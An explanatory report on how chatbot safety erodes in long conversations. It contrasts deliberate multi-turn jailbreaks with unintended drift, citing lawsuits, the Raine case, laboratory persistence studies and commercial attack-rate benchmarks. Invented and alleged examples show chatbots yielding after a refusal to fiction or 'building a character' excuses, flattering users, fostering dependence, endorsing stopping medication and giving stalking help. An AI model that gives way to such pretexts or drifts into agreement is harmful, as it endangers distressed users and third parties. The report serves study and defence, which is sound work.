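# Deliberate attacks and unintended drift as causes of safety failures in long chatbot conversations

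## What does it mean for a chatbot's safety to erode in a long conversation?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, which is software trained on a vast body of writing to produce text piece by piece. The companies that make these chatbots also train them to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon, and to take special care with certain messages, such as those that mention suicide. Researchers and at least one of these companies have found that this safety training can work for a user's first message and fail much later in the same conversation.

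Some of these late failures happen because a user deliberately keeps trying to break the safeguards until something works. Others happen when the user has no such aim, but the user and chatbot drift into a dangerous conversation together. It is still unclear how much of the problem comes from each.

### Turns and context

A turn is one message, from the user or from the chatbot. The user's opening message is turn 1 and the first reply is turn 2. Some researchers instead count exchanges, each a message and its reply, which halves the number. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) numbers the opening message 0.

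The model itself keeps nothing between turns. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls each request for text "independent and stateless" in its developer guide, so the software around the model has to resend the earlier messages with the new one to continue a conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for Claude, describes the same cycle. The input at each turn is the whole conversation so far plus the user's latest message, and the reply becomes part of the next input. When the model writes the 50th message in a conversation, it works from the previous 49, and 24 of those are its own replies.

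The context window is the limit on how much text a model can use for one answer, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Anthropic's current models take up to a million tokens, enough for several long novels. When a conversation outgrows the window, the chat software may drop the oldest messages or replace the early part with a summary, which developers call compaction. Either way, something the user disclosed at turn 3 can be reduced to a phrase or lost. Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised this worry in Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*, asking which facts a model includes in such a summary. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows, even when it fits inside the window.

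A model's earlier replies also influence its later ones, so forgetting is only part of the erosion. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic describes a test that uses prefilling, in which a newer model continues a real conversation that an older model handled, sometimes badly, as if the earlier replies were its own. The company compares this to "steering a ship that's already moving" because the model tends to stay consistent with what came before. A poor answer at turn 20 can therefore affect turn 22, since it is part of the text from which the model produces that reply.

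### Safety training and its short exchanges

After its first training, a language model will continue almost any text. Developers then adjust it, largely through reinforcement learning, in which people or other software score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Anthropic bases its scores partly on human feedback and partly on material that reflects the company's idea of Claude's character. It also starts every conversation on its website with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. Separate small models called classifiers scan the conversation. On Claude's website a classifier can trigger a banner with helpline numbers, and ChatGPT's classifiers can block a reply.

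A safe answer does not have to be a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and direct them to help, which in the United States means the 988 crisis line. With GPT-5 it added a method called safe completions, in which the model gives as much help as the safety limits allow, which may mean a general answer without the dangerous detail. Testers in different studies apply different rules for what counts as "safe".

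Salmani and Lewis write that most safety training relies on single harmful prompts and on feedback about isolated replies, and that tests with several turns typically stop after three to ten. Cheng and Kang (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, likewise criticize mental health tests, most of which check one reply for forbidden words. Training on short exchanges is a problem if models don't learn a general rule from it that they apply at any length. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that safe behaviour learned from single exchanges did not reliably carry over to longer ones.

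The large developers now test multi-turn conversations as well as single messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, covers automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger usually isn't evident from any single message. Academic tests have also become more fine-grained. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), from Vals AI and Stanford University, keeps a scenario fixed and varies how a simulated teenager responds to the chatbot.

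### Erosion is a change, not a level

Erosion here means a fall in the rate of safe responses as a conversation grows longer. To measure it, a tester runs many conversations and has a judge, usually another model, label each reply safe or unsafe. The safe-response rate at turn n, written s(n), is the share of replies at that turn labeled safe. The first reply comes at turn 2, so the erosion by turn n is the drop from that starting rate, s(2) − s(n).

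The figures in this table are invented.

| Chatbot | First reply (turn 2) | Turn 10 | Turn 50 | Erosion by turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 90% | 60% | 38 points |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | none |
| C | 80% | 78% | 75% | 5 points |

Chatbot A has eroded badly. Chatbot B is just as unsafe at turn 50, but it has not eroded, because it was equally unsafe at the start. A test with one message would have exposed its fault. A tester who looked only at first replies would rank A well above C, even though a user fifty turns in would be safer with C.

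The definition rules out some things that look like erosion. One is plain exposure. Suppose a chatbot's replies are 98% safe at every turn and its failures are independent of one another. A conversation of 50 turns contains 25 replies, and the chance that at least one of them is unsafe is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. Long conversations would then contain many more failures than short ones although nothing had eroded. (Real failures are probably not independent, given how strongly earlier replies influence later ones, but the point about counting stands.)

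A change of subject can also look like erosion. If users ask about recipes at the start and about overdoses at turn 50, the safe-response rate will fall because the questions got harder. A fair comparison keeps the request, or at least the user's goal, the same. Published scores often do not allow this. In Anthropic's post, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 98.6% on single messages with clear risk and 86% on multi-turn scenarios. Some of that gap may be erosion, but the two scores can't show how much, because the tests use different material and different criteria. The multi-turn test also checks, for example, whether the model asks clarifying questions.

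Data from real users are also hard to interpret because only some conversations reach turn 50. People who talk to a chatbot for hours may be lonelier, more distressed or more determined than people who leave after one answer. Comparing early turns in all conversations with late turns in the long ones therefore mixes the effect of length with differences between the people who stay and those who leave. It is cleaner to compare early and late turns within the same long conversations.

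Erosion is also hard to measure, whatever sample is used, because the right answer can change as the conversation goes on. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request which looks ordinary by itself may mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. Answering a question about the height of a bridge is harmless at turn 1, but the same factual reply may be a serious failure forty turns after the user has written about wanting to die, even though the model's behaviour towards that question has not changed. A judge that sees only the latest message and reply will miss this and report less erosion than there was.

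### OpenAI's August 2025 statement

The best-known acknowledgement by a developer of this erosion is OpenAI's post of 26 August 2025 about its suicide safeguards. The company wrote that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

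OpenAI said it published sooner than planned because of "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It named no case, but the Los Angeles Times reported in *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025) that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company the same day.

The statement is credible because OpenAI has the fullest view of how its product behaves, and because it was plainly unflattering to publish. But it is also vague, since OpenAI didn't give failure rates for early or late in a conversation, the length at which problems begin, or the cause. The hotline example fits the definition of erosion well because the concern is the same at both points and only the later answer is unsafe. But the example doesn't show whether the person simply kept talking about their despair in between or tried to get past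 the refusals.

OpenAI has since reported progress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected as likely to go wrong. In May 2026 it still described recognising risk that only becomes clear over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge".

### Two ways to reach the same bad answer

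Both of the following conversations are invented.

At turn 1, a man asks a chatbot to write a message that will trick strangers into handing over their bank passwords. The chatbot refuses at turn 2. He then says that he is writing a crime novel, and over the next twenty turns the chatbot helps him with the plot, a villain who runs this sort of fraud, and a scene in which the villain sits down to write. At turn 23 he asks what exactly the villain types, and the chatbot produces it. At turn 25 he asks for the text again without the story around it, and the chatbot replies with the message it refused to write at turn 2.

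A woman asks a chatbot how to sleep better after a divorce and gets sensible advice. She returns to the same conversation most nights. The chatbot is warm and nearly always agrees with her. Around turn 60, she writes that her friends are tired of hearing about it, and the chatbot answers that it will never be tired of her. At turn 101, she mentions that she has stopped taking the tablets her doctor prescribed and feels clearer than she has in years. The chatbot congratulates her. If she had opened the conversation with that message, it would probably have urged her to call the doctor.

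The man's conversation is a deliberate attack, in which a user knowingly tries to get output that the safeguards exist to prevent. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, built for this purpose, and a multi-turn attack is a jailbreak spread over several messages. The woman's conversation is unintended drift, in which a conversation moves into unsafe behaviour without the user trying to defeat the safeguards. "Unintended" describes only the user's intent, not whether the developer could have foreseen the outcome or should answer for it.

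A conversation with a deliberate attacker and one that drifts unintentionally can look identical in a table of safe-response rates, with a safe reply at the start and an unsafe one later. The distinction can also blur in research papers. Salmani and Lewis open with the deaths of distressed chatbot users, then run their experiment with a simulated user instructed to keep pursuing a harmful goal. They say they are not claiming that the real cases happened through the mechanism they propose. Cheng and Kang suspect instead that a model's own attempts at comfort and empathy lead it to give unsafe replies. Evidence for one explanation does not necessarily support the other.

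### What depends on the relative size of the two

The first decision is which threats to plan for. A threat model is a description of what can cause harm, by what route and with what resources. Planning for the man means assuming a patient person who will start again after every refusal. OpenAI's test for GPT-6 Astra reflects this assumption. It allows several attacks, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. Planning for the woman means assuming a long conversation between a person in a bad state and a chatbot that agrees too readily, with no skill and no second attempt. The man's victims are strangers, while the woman is herself the person at risk.

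The frequency of failures also has to be estimated differently for attacks and for drift, and a failure rate for one is of little use in estimating the other. A laboratory can measure how often an attack succeeds once someone tries it, but the number of such failures in the world also depends on how many people try and how long they persist, which can change within days if a working method spreads online. Estimating failures from drift starts with ordinary use, and requires knowing how many conversations run long, how many of those involve someone vulnerable, and how often the replies then become unsafe.

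The distinction also affects how money and staff time are best spent. Some measures protect safeguards from people trying to defeat them, such as training a model against automated attackers or closing the accounts of people who misuse it. Others protect the user from harm caused by the conversation itself, such as reminders to take a break, helpline banners or a way to alert a trusted contact. A model that applied the same standards at turn 100 as at turn 2 would help in both cases, but many of the cheaper measures would help in only one. For example, a reminder to take a break would do little to stop the man with the novel, and closing the woman's account would do nothing about the tablets.

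## How can a deliberate attack be told apart from unintended drift?

Researchers describe many test conversations as "adversarial", a word that covers several different things. To classify a real conversation, a reader has to ask separately what the user wanted, whether the user knew of a safeguard, whether the user did anything to defeat it, and who could have been harmed.

### Aim, awareness, strategy and victim

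A user's aim is what they hope to get from the conversation, such as a working scam message or company at night. This aim can change partway through, and a person in crisis may not have a settled one.

Awareness means knowing that the chatbot should withhold something. A refusal or a helpline number makes most users aware, even if they weren't before. Someone who asks a dangerous question and gets an immediate answer may never learn that a safeguard existed.

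A strategy is something the user does because of that knowledge, and strategies vary in sophistication. Some users just plead, some invent a reason for asking, and a few use a tested and published technique. Simple repetition is the hardest to classify because it can wear down a refusal even when the user is only insisting and has no idea why it might work.

The person at risk may be the user, someone else or both, but the victim's identity is weak evidence of the user's intent. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate and his mother's each sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI wanted the federal suit dismissed as a duplicate. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, partly because a chatbot's role in harm to a third party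 is a different question from its role in a user's self-harm. Although Soelberg killed someone else, on the family's account he believed what the chatbot told him and was not trying to break any safeguard.

### Five kinds of user

| User | Aim | Aware of the safeguard? | Strategy to defeat it? | Who stands to be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker | Prohibited output | Yes | Yes, often a practised one | Usually other people |
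| Ill-intentioned user without tricks | Help with hurting someone | Perhaps not | No | Other people |
| Curious tester | To see whether the safeguard holds | Yes | Often | Usually nobody |
| Distressed user who pushes past refusals | Relief, or information that could hurt them | Yes, after the first refusal | Sometimes, usually a simple one | The user |
| User with no idea that anything is wrong | Ordinary help or company | No | No | The user, sometimes others |

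The skilled attacker and the curious tester are both clearly making deliberate attacks, even if the tester deletes the result a minute later. A count of attacks will therefore include many whose results nobody meant to use.

Drift is clearest when the user has no idea that anything is wrong. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks's lawyers allege that ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no earlier mental illness. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives the account of the parents of a Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026. They say he had begun reading Marcus Aurelius and first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult, because he wanted to avoid anything harmful. They allege that over three months the chatbot steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about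 death. He later asked it directly about ending his life, so his awareness that something was wrong may have changed during the conversations.

That leaves the distressed user who pushes past refusals and the ill-intentioned user who uses no tricks. Neither fits easily under "attack" or "drift".

### Harmful intent without skill

A person who wants to hurt others and simply asks a chatbot for help is dangerous, but isn't necessarily attacking its safeguards. If the chatbot helps straight away, it hasn't drifted either, because it was unsafe from the start.

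Several lawsuits concern users who allegedly fit this description. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" in its conversations with the accused gunman. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. One victim's lawyers say OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account, and the user got around the ban by opening another, which did not involve tricking the model itself.

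In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, tested how chatbots respond to this kind of user. They created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys on ten services, which Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. They used 18 scenarios set in the United States and the European Union, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. In each conversation, according to The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*, the supposed teenager showed clear signs of distress, then asked about past acts of violence, and finally asked about targets and weapons. The testers did not hide these warning signs, and the conversations took no technical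 skill.

Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Claude did best, actively discouraging the user in 76% of its responses, and My AI also refused more often than it helped. CCDH's own announcement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, describes the other eight as "regularly willing to assist" people planning attacks.

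Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings eyebrow-raising but apparently limited in scope and statistical rigour. Eighteen scenarios is a small number, and replies within one conversation influence each other, so the percentages are less precise than they look. They also apply only to the chatbots of late 2025. Still, a rate of 97% or 100% is too high to blame on a few unlucky scenarios. The published figures don't show erosion over the conversation, because they include no comparison with the same final question asked at turn 1. They do show that many of these chatbots would help a user who had made a violent purpose fairly obvious, so an attacker didn't need a jailbreak.

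Anyone who had only the test's logs would have classified the researchers behind the accounts as would-be attackers, although none of them was 13 or wanted to hurt anyone.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old mentioned earlier, depends partly on whether he deliberately bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards or the conversations drifted into harm without that intent. Both sides quote from those conversations. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, say the chatbot drew their son in and helped him die. OpenAI says he broke its rules and got around its safeguards.

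Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* sets out the family's case, and its contents are allegations. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and numbness, and in December he told it that he found the thought of suicide calming. Over the next few months he asked about methods. The chatbot answered in detail, sometimes adding crisis resources, and he asked further questions. By March 2025 he was using it for nearly four hours a day. He died on 11 April.

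His parents blame OpenAI's decisions as well as ChatGPT's individual replies. They say that ChatGPT was originally told to refuse outright to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". They also say that in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

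In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that if anything could be called a cause of the death, it was at least partly Adam's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as Hindustan Times quotes from an NBC News report. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that OpenAI counted more than 100 times the chatbot had directed him to seek help. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI's most important claim for classification is that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports. OpenAI's terms forbid users to "bypass any protective measures", according to the news report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety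 features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to act.

The complaint contains an example of such a disguise. In March 2025, after Adam asked about methods, ChatGPT offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and added that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked something more specific, it at first resisted and gave crisis resources, but it gave him the information after he said he was building a character. The family argues that the chatbot had taught him how to get around its safeguards, and that its mention of personal reasons shows it had recognised that his reasons were probably personal.

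Taken alone, Adam's message about a character fits the definition of a deliberate attack, because he gave a reason that his parents say was false to get past a refusal he had just received. But the excuse was one short sentence, and the chatbot had suggested it. Elsewhere he hid very little. The family quotes several messages in which he said outright that he was going to kill himself, and says that in his last exchange with the chatbot he told it what he was preparing and it carried on with the subject. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If so, he wasn't hiding much from the company's systems, although this monitoring ran separately from the model that wrote the replies.

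OpenAI can cite the 100 or more referrals to help as evidence that Adam knew the chatbot was meant to steer him away from suicide. His parents can cite them as evidence that the model repeatedly detected the danger and still continued the conversation.

In the excerpts quoted in the complaint, Adam looks much more like a distressed user who sometimes pushed past a refusal than like someone attacking the system. The full record could change that reading. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selective portions of the chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The complete logs could show how often Adam used a cover story, whether he or the chatbot introduced each one, and which of his open statements were in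 the same conversation as the dangerous replies. A model doesn't automatically have access to a user's other conversations, so a confession in one chat may not have affected its answer in another.

No court appears to have decided whether Adam's use was misuse. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the case with eleven other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition, and paused all twelve until a trial judge took charge of them (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI said later that month that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). By mid-October, there were four new private suits whose backers expected them to join the coordinated proceeding, and eight state attorneys general had sued separately (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

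### One transcript, two readings

Even a complete transcript may not reveal the user's intent. In this invented conversation, a user asks at turn 1 how to cope with a breakup. The chatbot is sympathetic, and by turn 20 it is calling the former partner, Daniel, manipulative. At turn 27 the user asks how to secretly track Daniel's location through an account they used to share. The chatbot refuses at turn 28 and explains that this would be stalking. The user points out that the chatbot called Daniel manipulative, and the chatbot apologises but still refuses. At turn 31 the user writes that they are frightened of Daniel and need to know if he comes near their flat, and at turn 32 the chatbot explains how to track him.

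On a hostile reading, the user wanted to stalk Daniel all along. When one argument failed, they invented a fear that would be harder to dismiss. The conversation is then a multi-turn attack, and Daniel is the person in danger.

The same words could come from someone who is afraid. Daniel may have threatened them, and they may have been too ashamed to mention it earlier. Or their fear may have grown as the chatbot kept agreeing that he was a bad man. In either case, turn 31 is a sincere disclosure and the conversation has drifted. The reply at turn 32 is still unsafe. A better one would have helped the user secure their own accounts and contact the police or a domestic abuse service.

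A coder, meaning a person or model that labels transcripts for a study, could establish several facts from this conversation. The user knew about the safeguard from turn 28 and gave a new reason after the refusal. The chatbot had already encouraged the user's view of Daniel, and at turn 32 it gave help that it had withheld four turns earlier. But the coder couldn't tell whether the fear was real, when it began, or which of the two people was in danger. A defence built into the chatbot can weigh a benign reading against a hostile one without choosing between them, whereas a coder whose form offers only "attack" and "drift" has to guess.

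More data would help in some cases. The hostile reading would be much more likely if the same account had opened three new conversations and tried a different excuse in each, and less likely if the user had mentioned threats from Daniel weeks earlier. A technical trick, such as a request written in code, is also good evidence of a strategy, but its absence proves little because a user can deceive the chatbot with a plain lie. Coders would do better to record what is visible (a refusal, a changed reason, a known technique) separately from their guess about intent, and to be allowed to answer "can't tell".

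### Should intent be the test at all?

Since intent is so hard to determine, one option is to classify conversations by the pressure on the model instead. Pressure means anything in the text that makes an unsafe reply more likely, such as a repeated request, a new excuse or a long run of agreement.

The best argument for this view starts from how the model works. It has no access to the user's mind. If a stalker and a frightened person send exactly the same messages, and the software supplies the same background information, the chance of an unsafe reply is the same for both. For a given kind of user, the overall chance of an unsafe reply is

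P(unsafe | user) = Σ P(conversation | user) × P(unsafe | conversation)

where the sum runs over all the conversations that such a user might have. The kind of user affects only the first term, which is how likely each conversation is. The second term belongs to the model, and it is the part that safety training can change.

The argument also has a moral side, because some safeguards exist for people who will try to get past them. A child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle has to work against a child who is trying to open it, and a manufacturer whose cap came off with one twist could not reasonably blame the child for misusing the bottle. Suicide safeguards are similar, because a person in crisis may well want the information that the chatbot ought to withhold. The Raines' legal theory fits this reasoning. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains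 that they consider ChatGPT a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Bernard and Hendrix note that the state attorneys general go further and treat the ease of getting around some guardrails as evidence against OpenAI.

Another family wants limits that stay in place whatever explanation a user gives. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly coached her off her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents point out that no user can override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text under OpenAI's published rules, while the guidance on medical advice carries less authority. OpenAI has called the case heartbreaking and said it has since discontinued the model she used.

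The case for keeping intent rests on the first term of the formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of conversation gets an unsafe reply 20% of the time. If attackers steer half their attempts into it, they succeed that way in 10% of attempts. If ordinary users stumble into it once in a thousand conversations, they get an unsafe reply that way in 0.02% of conversations. The same weakness in the model thus produces rates that differ by a factor of 500. Attackers also respond to repairs. When a developer fixes that weakness, they look for another, while ordinary users go on talking as before and are safer. Predicting failures therefore requires knowing whether attackers or ordinary users are producing them.

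Intent also matters for fairness to honest users. A chatbot can't check whether someone is really writing a novel, so a developer who must prevent every false excuse from working will have to refuse many honest users too. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, IBTimes UK reports. A hard limit on prescription advice would affect many of them. OpenAI also complains, with some justification, that a user who lies deprives the model of information it needs to answer safely.

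Pressure seems the better test of whether a particular reply was a failure, because it depends only on what the model should have done with the text it had. Intent is still needed to estimate how often such failures will happen and how they will change after a repair. Sorting by intent alone would put a suicidal teenager's one-sentence excuse in the same category as a skilled attacker's month of work. A developer relying on that category might spend its money on defences against sophisticated jailbreaks, even though the excuse "I'm building a character" had been enough to get past the safeguard.

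## How far does safety fall when someone is trying to break it?

In laboratory tests, a persistent simulated attacker has cut the share of safe replies from small open models from almost all to less than half. Newer commercial models generally resist better, but they vary greatly. These results measure how often models fail under attack, not how often they fail in ordinary use.

### Fifty-one replies to a hostile user

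In a September 2026 study, Salmani and Lewis followed attacks for much longer than most testers do. They used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation opened with one of two harmful requests, either for medical guidance that ought to come from a clinician, such as drug doses, or for dangerous information about building weapons.

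A second copy of the same model then played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the original request, so the attacker was never more capable than its target. It used none of the well-known jailbreak tricks and mostly just persisted, which an angry or desperate person could do as well as an expert. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

The two researchers call a message's number its "depth", counting the opening request as 0. The model's replies have odd depths, so depth 11 is its sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

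For the short conversations, the researchers built complete trees, generating two possible next messages at each step for both the model and the hostile user. A tree therefore has two first replies from the model, eight second replies and, at depth 11, 2,048 sixth replies. This removes the risk of picking an unusually good or bad path by chance, but the number of branches doubles with every message, and the tree soon becomes too large to compute. For the long conversations, they followed single paths, 2,500 for each combination of model and request.

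| Model | Request | Safe at reply 1 | Safe at reply 6 (depth 11) | Safe at reply 51 (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safety had fallen by between 56 and 78 points by the 51st reply. In every row, at least two-thirds of that fall had happened by the sixth reply. Salmani and Lewis place its start around depth 3 or 4, just after the hostile user first pushes back. On their own figures, a test with six exchanges would have caught most of the fall, although they argue that short tests miss the problem. Such a test would have missed the slower decline afterwards, which never settled at a safe level.

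The starting rates are less certain than the later ones. Each row has only 20 first replies, two from each of ten trees, so Gemma's 85% is 17 out of 20, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 64% and 95%. The results for the long conversations repeat the same starting rates, which suggests that these rates come from the same few replies. Still, no reasonable correction to the starting rates would account for a fall to 15%.

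These are also rates per reply, and the conversations continued after the model gave an unsafe reply. An attacker who wanted the information only once would have stopped there, so the relevant number for that attacker is the chance of at least one unsafe reply in the conversation. With Llama and the medical request, this chance is at least 78%, since 78% of conversations had an unsafe reply at depth 101 alone.

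### Milder messages and worse replies

Salmani and Lewis also ran the hostile user's messages through the Llama Guard classifier. It marked many of the early messages as unsafe but more of the later ones as safe, and after depth 30 to 40 the safe share stayed near or above half for much of the conversation. Even so, the model's own safe-response rate kept falling.

The researchers suggest that earlier requests and concessions, which are still part of the text the model works from, make further concessions more likely. If the model reacted only to the latest message, milder messages should have brought safer replies.

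That may be right, but this result is weak evidence for it. Once a model has begun to help, the user doesn't need to say anything alarming. "Can you add more detail?" sounds harmless, but it can be a request for more of the prohibited material. The researchers similarly warn that a message labelled safe can still serve a harmful goal. The simulated attacker may also have drifted out of its role, since it too was a safety-trained chat model in a very long conversation. The graph of this pattern doesn't identify which model it covers, so it is hard to know how general the pattern is.

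Salmani and Lewis report no conversations with a non-hostile user, which would be a useful control. In one simple version, a friendly user would talk about gardening for a hundred messages and then make the same weapons request. If the model refused as reliably as at the start, length alone would not explain the fall in safety. In another version, the user would ask for the prohibited material once, accept the refusal, and ask again much later.

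Without such comparisons, the figures combine the effects of length, repetition, hostile content and the model's own earlier mistakes. The researchers accept this and describe their result as a loss of safety under sustained persistence, not as an effect of the number of turns. We can therefore learn very little from the study about the divorced woman who talks to a chatbot every night and never challenges a refusal.

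### The choice of judge

The study is also limited by its reliance on a single judge model for its safe-response rates. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark, gives some idea of how much that could matter. It contains 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six user messages each, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. Language models wrote most of the scripts. The team tried the scripts on a panel of other models, kept the ones that worked, and used these to further train the models that wrote them. High success rates are therefore built into the benchmark, and its targets were small or older models such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini.

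The most useful result is that changing the judge can move an attack success rate by more than 50 points, about as much as the safe-response rates in the table above fell by the sixth reply. When the team ran each script once against a small DeepSeek model, an earlier version of Llama Guard counted 83% of the attacks as successful, GPT-4o-mini counted 27%, and two newer judges counted 74% and 44%.

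Song and colleagues then had people check a sample. Llama Guard had wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless answers from the DeepSeek model and 56% of those from another small model, Qwen3-8B, but only 2% from Llama 3.1 and none from GPT-4.1-mini. The GPT judge's verdicts matched the human readers' on only 13% of the DeepSeek answers, and in every mismatch the judge had passed an answer that the readers considered harmful.

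A judge would make the decline look steeper than it was if it graded later replies more harshly than first ones. A judge that was equally harsh throughout couldn't produce erosion by itself, because it would mark down the first replies too. First replies are often plain refusals, which are easy to label. Later replies tend to mix advice, warnings and partial help, and a judge might flag too many of them. It may also grade a reply more harshly when it can see the long hostile conversation around it. Salmani and Lewis mention comparing labels made with and without the surrounding conversation, but give no numbers.

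Even if half of the unsafe labels at depth 101 were mistakes, and the labels on first replies were right, the true safe-response rates would be between 58% and 72%, still a large drop from 85–100%. The fall seems real for these three models and two requests, but its exact size is uncertain, as is its size for other requests or for larger models.

### Attacks on commercial models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from the networking and security company Cisco, is the broadest 2026 comparison of commercial models. It covers 15 closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. The table gives attack success rates for some of the models, where lower is better.

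| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34% | 88% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34% | 8% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 64% | 29% |

The first and second columns come from different sets of prompts, so a drop from one to the other doesn't necessarily show erosion. All three Amazon models, for example, did far better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts. It is more likely that the single prompts happened to include tricks that work well on these models than that the models become safer the longer someone attacks them.

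Comparisons down a column are more informative because every model there faced the same kind of test. The two Grok rows show the same model with and without written reasoning before it answers. Turning this reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. Larger models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often as its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, which both failed about 12% of the time.

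Cisco announced the results in a post that also promotes a product it sells to protect AI systems from such attacks. The post calls weakness to multi-turn attacks a structural property of current models, which is hard to reconcile with the Amazon figures. It also cites Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), in which multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

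Conley and Chang are more careful in the report itself. They say that their team chose prompts partly because those prompts often succeed, that they tested models without the filters a finished product would have, and that the rates are not an estimate of real-world frequency.

All of these models have since had successors. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, October 2026) reports results for newer models, using 159 harmful requests. Within five exchanges, one automated attacker succeeded on 13.8% of the requests against GPT-5.6 Luna and 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five more exchanges on the requests that had failed raised the totals to 22.0% and 54.7%.

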